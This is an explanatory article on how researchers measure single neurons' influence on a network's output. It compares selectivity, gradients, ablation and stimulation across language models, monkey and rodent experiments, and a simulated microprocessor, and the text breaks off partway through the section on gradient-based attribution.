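# Measuring how single neurons affect a neural network's output, and the limits of explaining decisions by them

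## Hidden neurons and four questions about them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units, or neurons. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them, so a network can work well even though nobody knows what any one of its neurons does. Interpretability research tries to find out. One approach uses software to differentiate a trained network's output with respect to every neuron inside it, and uses the derivatives to rank the neurons by their influence on a given decision. Neuroscientists use related methods to study single cells in brains. They record a cell's activity, remove or silence the cell, or stimulate it.

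Researchers disagree about how much such measurements explain a decision, and about whether single neurons are the right things to measure. The common view in recent years has been that a network's concepts do not correspond to individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that view with experiments on a language model in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and reopened the dispute.

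### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. The first layer holds the input, such as pixel values or numbers that stand for words, and the last holds the output. The layers in between are called hidden because a user sees only the input and output. Each hidden neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, written h. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

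*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) identifies this weighted sum and nonlinearity as the basic function that artificial neurons share with biological ones. It compares the activation to a firing rate, the number of electrical pulses a cell emits per second. The likeness is rough, since most artificial networks have no internal noise and so produce exactly the same activations each time they receive the same input. An artificial neuron can also excite some of its neighbours and inhibit others, contrary to Dale's law for biological neurons.

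A large language model is a network that takes in text, split into word-like pieces called tokens, and produces a score for every token that could come next. Most such models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector is a running sum that starts as a representation of the token itself. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into scores. A neuron of a language model usually means one element of the hidden layer inside a feed-forward block, after the nonlinearity. The coordinates of the block's output are not neurons in this sense, because each one mixes contributions from every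 neuron in the block.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described what one of these neurons does. It has two sets of weights, a "key" k that it applies to the incoming vector x, and a "value" v, a fixed output vector. The activation measures how well x matches the key, and the block adds up the output vectors in proportion to the activations:

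h = f(k · x)

block output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + … + a constant

In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, one neuron in the first layer was most active on texts that end in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer on texts about television programmes. A neuron in layer 15 had an output vector that promoted "part" more than any other word, and 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most did continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". Such matches were rare even in the upper layers, where only about 3.5% of neurons most strongly promoted the word that came next in their top-activating text. A typical text also activated many neurons at once, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the word that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

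Llama and many other recent models use a gated version, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out for a single neuron. There are two reading vectors in place of one key:

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish, a smooth variant of ReLU, is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is active, and the second factor determines how strongly and with which sign. A gated neuron can thus have a strongly negative activation, in which case it subtracts its output vector from the running sum. The sign has meaning only in relation to that vector, because reversing both w_in and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are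 Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the gated block as the same kind of sum, activations times fixed output vectors, so the older description still applies.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, according to *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025). *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same figure for the feed-forward blocks but also counts 196,608 elements of the attention blocks as neurons, so counts from different studies do not always refer to the same units. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), or about 2.3 million in total. Each neuron has a new activation at every token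 position, so the 8-billion-parameter model computes about 46 million activations for a text of 100 tokens.

### The metric and the partial derivative

A language model's output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "the decision" has to become a single number before anyone can measure a neuron's effect on it. That number is the metric, written m. Suppose that the model has received the words "The parents". English grammar calls for "are" and rules out "is", and a natural metric is the difference between the two scores:

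m = score of "are" − score of "is"

Arora and colleagues use this metric to study subject–verb agreement. The scores are logits, the raw values that the model turns into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The words are equally likely when m = 0, and "are" is about seven times as likely as "is" when m = 2. The choice of metric affects which neurons appear to matter. For example, a neuron that is active wherever a verb should come next might raise the scores of "are" and "is" equally. It would have no effect on m, even though it may make a verb much more likely to be the next word. It would have an effect if the metric were the score of "are" alone.

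Now imagine raising the activation of one neuron by a tiny amount δ, leaving the other neurons in its layer as they are and letting all later layers recompute. The metric shifts slightly. The ratio of that shift to δ, as δ shrinks towards zero, is the partial derivative of m with respect to h:

∂m/∂h = the limit, as δ → 0, of [m(h + δ) − m(h)] / δ

The derivative is "partial" because only one of many variables changes. It is the sensitivity of the metric to the neuron. In an invented example, if raising h from 2.00 to 2.01 raises m from 1.500 to 1.503, the sensitivity is about 0.3. A negative sensitivity means that slightly more activation would favour "is".

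Changing a feed-forward neuron's activation by a tiny amount δ adds δ times its output vector v to the residual stream. The sensitivity therefore depends on v and on how the later layers respond to a small step in that direction from the residual stream's current value. It does not depend on the neuron's reading weights, which determine how active the neuron is on a given input.

### Four questions

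*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides descriptions of a network component in the same way, into what causes it to activate and what happens downstream once it has. Descriptions of the downstream effects can be divided further by what an experimenter does to the neuron. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), a primer, states that most techniques for studying circuits in brains also work directly on artificial networks. Most of the procedures below have a version for each.

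| Question | In a brain | In a network | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the neuron active? | Record the cell while presenting many stimuli | Run many inputs and log the activation | Selectivity |
| How does the output respond to a small change in it? | No routine equivalent; the nearest would be a very faint stimulation of one cell | Calculate ∂m/∂h | Sensitivity |
| What happens when it is gone? | Destroy or silence the cell | Replace the activation by zero, an average or a value from another input | Ablation |
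| What happens when it is forced up or down? | Stimulate or inhibit the cell with current or light | Set the activation higher or lower than the input would make it | Driving (also steering or stimulation) |

Lindsay points out that an experimenter can observe every unit of an artificial network at once and alter any of them, which biologists cannot do even with the simplest animals.

Selectivity is the classic subject of single-cell recording. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats measuring it as the same exercise in brains and artificial networks, which is to map which features of the input change a single neuron's activity. Selectivity ranges from the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother, to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues class the usual method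 for networks, collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most, as correlational. It shows what tends to accompany the activation, but not what caused it or what effects it had.

Removing a single neuron from a brain is technically difficult, though *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) predicted that optogenetics (the control of genetically modified cells with light) and precisely aimed laser stimulation would make it easier. In an artificial network it takes one line of code, but the experimenter has to choose a value to replace the neuron's activation. Zero is the simplest choice. Arora and colleagues mostly use the neuron's average activation over a dataset, because zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training. A third option is the neuron's activation on a contrasting text. For example, putting its activation on "The parent" into a run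 on "The parents" tests whether the neuron carries the difference between singular and plural. This test cannot reveal anything the two texts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The experimenter also has to decide whether to replace the activation at one token position or at all of them.

With any of these values, ablation shows the effect of removing a neuron from a network that was trained with it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that this does not show whether the network benefited from developing a neuron with that selectivity.

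Driving, at least as Arora and colleagues use it, includes zero ablation as a special case. They multiply a neuron's activation by a number α. At α = 1 nothing changes, at α = 0 the neuron is silent, at α = 2 it is twice as active as the input made it, and negative values reverse its sign. On a plot of m against h for a fixed input, sensitivity is the slope of the curve at the present value of h. Zero ablation compares the height there with the height at h = 0, and driving measures the height at other values of h as well. The slope at one point does not determine the height at another unless the curve is a straight line. The plot does not show selectivity, because selectivity concerns what value h takes on each input.

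An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose neurons A and B are each 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, so both are perfectly selective for plural subjects. Let m equal A + B, capped at 1. After "The parents", A, B and m are all 1. The sensitivity of m to each neuron is zero because the sum is already above the cap. Removing A alone leaves m at 1 because B is still 1, and raising A to 5 also leaves m at 1. After "The parent", both neurons are 0, and raising A to 1 raises m from 0 to 1.

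A neuron or group is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the others preserves the output. In the same case, after "The parents", A and B are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. The pair is necessary, because m falls to 0 without it. Sufficiency in this sense is stricter than driving the output, because a neuron that changes the output when an experimenter forces it up does so with the rest of the network still working.

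Real networks show such gaps too. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) compared selectivity with sensitivity in VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, because the link between a cell's preferences and its influence on later stages is hard to study in animals. Their units were feature maps, each a grid of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. For 20 object categories, they calculated how far each map's response to the category differed from its average response (selectivity) and how its activity would have to change to make the network more likely to choose that category (sensitivity). The correlation between the two was better than chance but modest, rising from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late ones. Some maps in the last four layers responded strongly to a category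 but had a negative gradient for it, so more activity would have made the network less likely to choose it.

Lindsay and Miller then scaled the maps' activity up or down to help the network find an object in cluttered images. Scaling by gradient helped more than scaling by selectivity in the middle layers, and the two did equally well at the last layers. These results are for whole maps in one image network, and the correlations may differ for single neurons in a language model. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* discusses classification networks in which removing a single neuron usually had little effect on accuracy, and the size of the effect did not correlate strongly with the neuron's selectivity.

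### One output or many

A question about how a neuron affects the output can concern one text or a whole class of texts. Sharkey and colleagues trace two strands of interpretability research to this difference. One is about why a model made a particular decision, such as preferring "are" after "The parents", and the other is about how it solves a general kind of problem, such as making verbs agree with their subjects.

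The measurements differ in how many inputs they use. Selectivity is defined over many inputs, since a single activation cannot show which inputs a neuron responds to most. Sensitivity is measured on one input, and the same neuron may have a different value, or the opposite sign, on the next. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a course text on finding which parts of an image sway a classifier, lists as a drawback of one such method that it analyses a single image at a time and yields nothing general. Ablation and driving can be applied to one text or to thousands.

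Researchers who want a general result usually average each neuron's score over many inputs. Arora and colleagues average over 300 pairs of sentences, pick the neurons with the highest averages, and test them on 40 held-out pairs. But averages can mislead about single cases. A neuron could push towards the correct verb in short sentences and away from it in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. Its average score could be near zero even though it affects every output. A neuron that decides the outcome for one unusual subject noun would also have a low average over 300 pairs.

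## What experiments on single neurons in brains can show

Neuroscientists were asking how much one cell can explain long before anyone trained large artificial networks. In 1972 the British vision researcher Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology" in *Single Units and Sensation*, which summarized the case for single neurons in five "dogmas". The first is that nervous function is best understood at the level of interactions between cells, rather than at a coarser or finer level. The second is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that development and experience tune each cell to a pattern that recurs in the stimulation. The fourth is that what a person perceives corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number, each representing something about as complex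 as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the cell's pattern is present.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that come close to being grandmother neurons. They recorded from epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Some neurons there fired for very different photographs of one person or landmark and hardly at all for other pictures, and a few also fired for the person's written name. Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells. They are probably not grandmother neurons in the strict sense, because an experimenter can show a patient only a limited set of pictures, and a cell that fired for one actress might also fire for people who were not in the set. In 2008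 Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued for a sparse code, in which a small fraction of cells represents each person, rather than a code with one cell per person. The recordings also measure only what a neuron responds to, not what its firing causes.

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, asked whether single neurons are accurate enough to account for an animal's decisions. They worked on the middle temporal area (MT) of rhesus monkeys, where more than 90% of neurons respond best to motion in a particular direction. A monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for one or two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest appeared at random places, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The experimenters matched the patch's position, size, speed and axis of motion to the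 neuron they were recording, so that the monkey had good reason to rely on that neuron.

To score a neuron on the same scale as the monkey, Newsome and colleagues imagined an observer who sees only two spike counts, one from the recorded neuron and one from an "antineuron" that is identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. The observer picks the direction preferred by whichever cell fired more. The real neuron's responses to both directions are enough to calculate how often this rule would give the right answer. The threshold is the percentage of coherently moving dots at which 82% of answers are correct. For one neuron it was 4.4%, against 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials, so the observer would have done slightly better than the monkey. Of the 60 neurons in the sample, 76% had a threshold within a factor of two of the monkey's.

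This is surprising, because the monkey has many such neurons and could average them. Shared noise is a likely reason that averaging helps so little. Suppose that each neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial with variance σ², and that the variations of any two neurons have correlation c. The average of n neurons then has variance

σ² × [c + (1 − c)/n]

Averaging 100 neurons reduces the variance a hundredfold if their noise is independent (c = 0), but if c = 0.2, averaging reduces it at most fivefold, however many neurons are included. Shared noise also affects what researchers can infer from a neuron's activity about its part in the decision.

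### Predicting a choice without contributing to it

The usual measure of how closely a neuron's activity follows an animal's decisions is choice probability. The experimenter presents exactly the same stimulus, such as moving dots with no net direction, on many trials. The animal's answer and the neuron's spike count still vary from trial to trial. Choice probability is the chance that a randomly drawn trial with the neuron's preferred answer has a higher spike count than a randomly drawn trial with the other answer. A value of 0.5 means that the spike count doesn't help predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly. In an invented example, a neuron that prefers "right" fires 12, 15 and 18 spikes on trials answered "right", and 10, 14 and 16 on trials answered "left". The "right" trial has the higher count in six of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability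 is about 0.67.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, measured choice probability in two areas while monkeys judged the direction of motion. It averaged 0.54 over 90 neurons in MT and 0.70 over 96 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which lies further along the route from vision to eye movements. LIP neurons also looked more like part of a decision process, because their firing rose or fell gradually while the monkey watched, and more steeply when the motion was stronger, as it would if the cells were adding up evidence.

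A high choice probability suggests that the neuron contributes heavily to the decision. Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, worked out when that inference holds in the standard model of such decisions. The model adds up the responses r of n sensory neurons, each multiplied by a read-out weight w, into a decision variable D:

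D = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The animal makes choice 1 if D exceeds a threshold and choice 2 if it does not. Let C be the table of noise covariances, in which Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of neurons i and j over repeats of one stimulus and Cᵢᵢ is the variance of neuron i. If the animal makes the two choices equally often, the choice probability of neuron i is approximately

CPᵢ ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) × (Cw)ᵢ / √(Cᵢᵢ × wᵀCw)

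The fraction on the right is the correlation between neuron i's response and the decision variable. Since √2/π is about 0.45, a correlation of 0.2 gives a choice probability of about 0.59. The numerator shows where the correlation comes from:

(Cw)ᵢ = wᵢCᵢᵢ + the sum of wⱼCᵢⱼ over all other neurons j

The first term is the neuron's own contribution, and the second is noise it shares with neurons that contribute. Setting wᵢ to zero removes only the first term. A neuron that doesn't influence the decision can therefore still predict it, if its noise correlates with that of neurons that do influence the decision.

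Haefner (2015), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, gives a case in which this happens to a whole population. The animal averages a large pool of neurons and ignores a second pool. If c₁ is the average noise correlation within the pool that the animal uses, and c₂ the average correlation between the two pools, the choice probabilities are:

- used neurons: 1/2 + 0.45 × √c₁
- ignored neurons: 1/2 + 0.45 × c₂/√c₁

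With invented values of c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.05, the used neurons have a choice probability of about 0.64 and the ignored ones about 0.57. The value for the ignored neurons is higher than the average that Katz and colleagues found in MT. If c₂ equals c₁, choice probability cannot distinguish the two pools. Haefner also shows that choice probabilities increase when the animal favours one answer. If 80% of choices go one way, the formula puts them about 10% further from 0.5 than when choices divide evenly.

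Even among the neurons that the animal uses, choice probability is a poor measure of how much any one neuron matters. In a pool of 1,000 used neurons, each with a weight of 0.001, each neuron would have a choice probability of about 0.51 if their noise were independent. With a noise correlation of c₁ = 0.1, that rises to 0.64, although the weights are the same and removing one neuron would still take away only a thousandth of the average.

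In an artificial network, researchers can calculate a neuron's effect on the output directly. In the model above, the partial derivative of D with respect to rᵢ is wᵢ, which is 0.001 for each used neuron and zero for each ignored one, regardless of the noise covariances. When later stages are nonlinear, the derivative can vary with the input, but software can still compute it exactly for a given input. Choice probability in its original form would not be defined for most artificial networks, because they have no internal noise. A researcher could correlate activations with outputs over different inputs, but neurons with no effect on the output could still correlate with it because they share inputs with neurons that do affect it.

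Haefner and colleagues showed that the formula can be used in reverse to infer a brain's read-out weights from choice probabilities and noise correlations. In practice, this requires good estimates of the correlations across the whole population, including neurons that nobody recorded. In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu and colleagues instead simulated groups of neurons in an area that combines vision with the sense of balance. They found that models with selective read-out explained the measured choice probabilities better than models with correlated noise alone, though correlated noise probably contributed too.

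All of these calculations assume that signals run from sensory neurons to the decision, but signals may also run the other way. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* notes that choice probabilities may come from top-down signals, in which case the neuron's activity would be partly a result of the decision. This is hard to rule out by analyzing recordings made under one stimulus, so neuroscientists turn to interventions.

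### Stimulating and silencing neurons

Newsome and colleagues describe both kinds of intervention in MT. They used a neurotoxin to destroy a small patch of MT on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many coherently moving dots to judge their direction in the part of the visual field that the patch had served. Its performance on the other side of the visual field did not change, which rules out a general loss of attention. It could also judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before, which rules out a general loss of vision. The monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, recovered only partly, so pathways outside MT evidently took over some of its function.

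A lesion cannot show which signal the area supplied. MT might only provide background excitation to another area that contains the actual direction signals. Microstimulation experiments led by Daniel Salzman, which Newsome and colleagues also report, tested this by adding activity that represented a known direction. Neighbouring MT neurons prefer similar directions because the area is organised in columns that each represent one direction. On half the trials, the experimenters passed a weak current (10 microamperes, at 200 pulses per second) through an electrode while the dots were on the screen. A current of this size directly activates cells within about 85 micrometres. If the monkey used MT's direction signals, its answers should have shifted towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred.

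The experimenters tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of these, the monkeys' answers shifted towards the direction the stimulated cells preferred. At one site the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and at another site the equivalent was 20.1%. Two sites only 250 micrometres apart, with opposite preferences, shifted the answers in opposite directions. When the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not cover, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) describes the display as near threshold, so the current competed with weak evidence. These experiments establish that activity in MT affects judgements of motion. But the current activated an unknown number of cells, some of which may have passed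 the excitation on to others, so the finding applies to a cluster and not to any single neuron.

Katz and colleagues then tested whether the areas whose activity best predicts the monkey's choice also affect it most. They infused muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for some hours, where they had previously recorded typical MT or LIP responses. Using an array of electrodes a millimetre away, they confirmed that the cells had stopped firing, and they estimated that the silenced region had a radius of 2.5 millimetres. They measured performance by the slope of the curve relating the monkey's choices to the strength of the motion.

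| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Reduction in slope | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The monkeys needed the area with the weaker correlation. Silencing LIP also did not bias them towards one answer or change how they weighted early and late evidence. A control task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, showed that the drug was working. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often, by 8.88% on average, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

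Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP's decision signals may reflect feedback or other secondary processes. They acknowledge that LIP might instead contribute to decisions but be dispensable because other areas carry the same information. LIP and those areas would then resemble the invented neurons A and B, either of which could produce the output without the other. The researchers looked for signs that the brain was compensating and found none, either within sessions or from one session to the next. Putting both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, to reduce any help from the other hemisphere, made no clear difference either.

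Later work makes compensation more plausible. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022), two monkeys judged moving dots and two others judged which of two flashes came first. Inactivating LIP on one side biased their decisions, but the bias faded within a session and weakened over successive sessions. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) notes that one-sided inactivation of LIP produced a bias in some studies and no effect in another. These results suggest that monkeys can make these decisions without LIP on one side, but a null result after silencing cannot show whether they normally rely on it.

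Researchers have since combined the two methods. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) compares choice probability before and after inactivation in MT and in V4, an area involved in the perception of form. It uses local field potentials, slow voltage changes that an electrode can still pick up after nearby cells stop firing. If these potentials still correlate with the choice after inactivation, that correlation cannot come from the inactivated cells' spikes.

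### How few neurons can affect behaviour

Muscimol and microstimulation act on many cells at once, but experimenters can also stimulate a single neuron. In 2008 researchers in Rotterdam and Berlin reported doing this in rats' barrel cortex, the area that receives signals from the whiskers. They first trained the rats to respond to weak microstimulation of the area. The rats responded by licking, according to *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour*, a conference abstract on this line of work. The experimenters then mixed in trials in which they made a single neuron fire a short burst, and catch trials with no stimulation. The rats responded significantly more often when the neuron fired than on catch trials. The effect was small, an extra response on about 5% of trials on average, and it varied greatly between cells. Excitatory neurons had weak effects, while apparently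 inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable ones.

Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that an excitatory neuron's effect on detection was related to how it responded to touch on the whiskers. Their data suggest that the rat's brain gives disproportionate weight to inhibitory neurons and to deep-layer neurons that respond strongly to touch. Here, unlike in LIP, a neuron's selectivity was some guide to its influence.

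Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, precisely controlled how many neurons they stimulated. They genetically modified neurons in the barrel cortex of mice so that light would activate them and active cells would glow. The mice learned to lick for sugar water when they detected stimulation, at first of the whole region and later of 200 chosen neurons. They responded on 88% of trials with 200 target neurons and on 11% of catch trials, which had no stimulation. The experimenters then stimulated smaller groups of 100, 75, 50, 25, 10 or 5 of the 200 neurons. Not every target responded to the light, so they counted the cells that actually became active. The mice began to detect the stimulation at about 14 active neurons, a threshold that fell as they learned, and their performance levelled off at about 37.

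These results are good evidence that very small groups of neurons can affect behaviour, but weaker evidence about what those neurons normally do. The experimenters chose cells that responded to light, regardless of any role in natural touch, and rewarded the mice for noticing when those cells were active. After this training, a mouse may be using the neurons in a way it never did before.

Dalgleish and colleagues also watched the surrounding cells during stimulation and found that their activity fell, roughly balancing the activity added. Such an experiment therefore differs from a partial derivative, which holds the other neurons in a layer fixed, because the animal's behaviour reflects both the stimulation and the neighbouring cells' reactions to it. The effect can also depend on timing. According to the conference abstract, each spike of a cell in the facial nucleus, which controls the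 whisker muscles, produced much the same twitch after a fixed delay, whereas the effect of a spike in motor cortex depended on the other spikes around it. A single number for a neuron's influence would therefore describe a cell in the facial nucleus much better than one in motor cortex.

### A test on a microprocessor

Nobody fully knows how a brain works, so it is hard to tell whether recording and lesioning lead to correct explanations. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried these methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and closely related to the one in the Atari games console. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip.

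Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still appeared. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and have no special connection with any game, although a researcher following the usual logic of lesion studies might conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong. They also plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, as a neuroscientist would plot a tuning curve. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness.

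Donkey Kong fails to start if any one of those transistors is disabled, so each is necessary for the game. But this doesn't mean that running Donkey Kong is their specific function. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed one operation at a time, such as repeating a single calculation. They add that tasks that isolate one function are extremely difficult, or impossible, to devise for brains.

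The lesson may not fully carry over to brains. A processor has one type of transistor and behaves deterministically, while brains have hundreds of cell types and are noisy. Neurons also have far more inputs than transistors, and a brain can reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording list most of these differences themselves and advise caution, though they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Their measure of success was also coarse, since it recorded only whether a game appeared. Lindsay's 2022 paper on testing the tools of systems neuroscience proposes a more brain-like test system, artificial neural networks, which learn their tasks as brains do.

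### Outgoing connections and populations

In 1988, Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small artificial network to work out the curvature of a surface from the shading in an image. Some hidden units developed receptive fields (patterns of light and dark that excite or inhibit a unit) like those of cells in visual cortex that neuroscientists often describe as detectors of bars or edges. But the units' connections to the output layer showed that they helped to estimate curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski called the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, and argued that a unit's function depends on both its receptive field and its projective field.

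Two feed-forward neurons in a language model with the same key would have identical selectivity, but if their output vectors pointed in opposite directions, one would raise the metric whenever the other lowered it. A researcher could not tell them apart from recordings alone. In a brain, mapping a receptive field takes an electrode and a set of stimuli, whereas finding a projective field means tracing a cell's connections or stimulating it and looking for effects elsewhere.

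Other neuroscientists object to the doctrine because they think single cells are the wrong unit. They hold that the joint activity of many neurons is what matters. The activity of n neurons at one moment is a point in a space with n axes, one for each neuron. A variable such as the direction of motion may correspond to a direction in that space that lies along none of the axes. R. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden defended this population view in a 2021 review. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) describe it as an increasingly strong trend in neuroscience and see a similar shift among researchers who study artificial networks.

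The model of choice probability fits this description. Its decision variable D is the population's position along the direction that the weights define. With 1,000 equal weights, there is no reason to single out any one neuron. The monkey experiments are compatible with such a read-out, since the successful interventions in MT all acted on clusters of neurons.

The population view has limits, because stimulating one cell did change what some rats reported. Jonas and Kording also note that in simple nervous systems, losing a single cell can markedly alter behaviour, as with individual interneurons in the worm *C. elegans* and the H1 neuron in the fly. Studying populations does not guarantee understanding either. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the chip's transistors to six components, some components closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed its signal for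 switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

The wiring diagram of the fruit fly brain is now detailed enough for researchers to build network models from it and differentiate them. *Saliency*, part of the documentation for the Connectome Interpreter software package, describes how to do this. A user picks a target neuron in the model and computes the derivative of its activation with respect to any other neuron, including ones deep inside the brain. If the model is linear, the derivative equals the "signed effective connectivity", which is the combined strength of the connections from one neuron to the other, with excitation and inhibition given opposite signs. If neurons saturate or have thresholds, the derivative also depends on how active they are, and therefore on the stimulus.

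Such a derivative is exact for the model, but how well it describes a living fly depends on assumptions that are not in the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording point out that maps of connections do not include the rule by which each neuron turns its inputs into output. A modeller therefore has to choose that rule, and the derivative changes with the choice.

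## Computing the sensitivity of an output to each neuron

An artificial network's code specifies every weight and nonlinearity, so software can calculate the derivative of a metric m with respect to every hidden neuron without the guesses that a model of the fly brain requires. Turning these derivatives into a fair ranking of the neurons is harder, and researchers have proposed several formulas for it. An invented metric that depends on three neurons is enough to show how the formulas differ:

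m = min(1, h₁ + h₂) + 0.5 × h₃

The activations are h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0.4, so m = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Neurons 1 and 2 share a term capped at 1, like the earlier neurons A and B. Removing either one alone therefore does not change m, but removing both lowers it by 1. Removing neuron 3 lowers m by 0.2.

### One forward and one backward pass

Backpropagation, which also computes the derivatives used in training, finds the output's sensitivity to every neuron at once. Nudging one neuron at a time would take a separate run for each of a language model's millions of activations.

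In the forward pass, the network processes the input as usual and the software stores the activations. The backward pass then starts from m and works towards the input, one layer at a time. Suppose it has already found the derivative of m with respect to every neuron j in some layer. In a simple layered network, a neuron i in the layer before can affect m only through those neurons, so the chain rule gives

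∂m/∂hᵢ = the sum over j of ∂m/∂hⱼ × f′(zⱼ) × wᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, zⱼ is the weighted sum that neuron j receives, and f′(zⱼ) is the slope of the nonlinearity at that value. The slope of ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

In the example, h₁ + h₂ = 2 is well above the cap, so the derivatives are 0 for neurons 1 and 2 and 0.5 for neuron 3. Suppose a neuron in the previous layer feeds neuron 1 with a weight of 3 and neuron 3 with a weight of 2. If neurons 1 and 3 are active ReLU neurons, the earlier neuron's derivative is 0 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The backward pass computes this kind of sum for every neuron in that layer, then moves back one layer and repeats the process.

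For a feed-forward neuron in a transformer, the result has a simple form:

∂m/∂hᵢ = vᵢ · g

where vᵢ is the neuron's output vector and g lists the derivatives of m with respect to the coordinates of the residual stream just after the block. The software needs only one vector g for each layer and token position, and a single multiplication by the block's output weights then gives the sensitivities of all its neurons. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, however many neurons there are. A different metric requires a new backward pass, but not a new forward pass.

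### Activation times derivative

Derivatives with respect to different neurons are not on a common scale. Suppose we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and constant term by a positive number c and divide its output weights by c. Because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), the neuron's activation becomes c times as large. The change in the output weights exactly cancels this, so the network computes the same output for every input. But the derivative with respect to the neuron is divided by c, because each unit of activation is now multiplied by smaller output weights when c is greater than 1, and by larger ones when c is less than 1. With c = 10, neuron 3 would have an activation of 4 and an output weight of 0.05, so its derivative would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. A ranking by derivative would put it lower, although the network would behave exactly as before.

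Multiplying the derivative by the activation removes the problem, because the two factors of c cancel:

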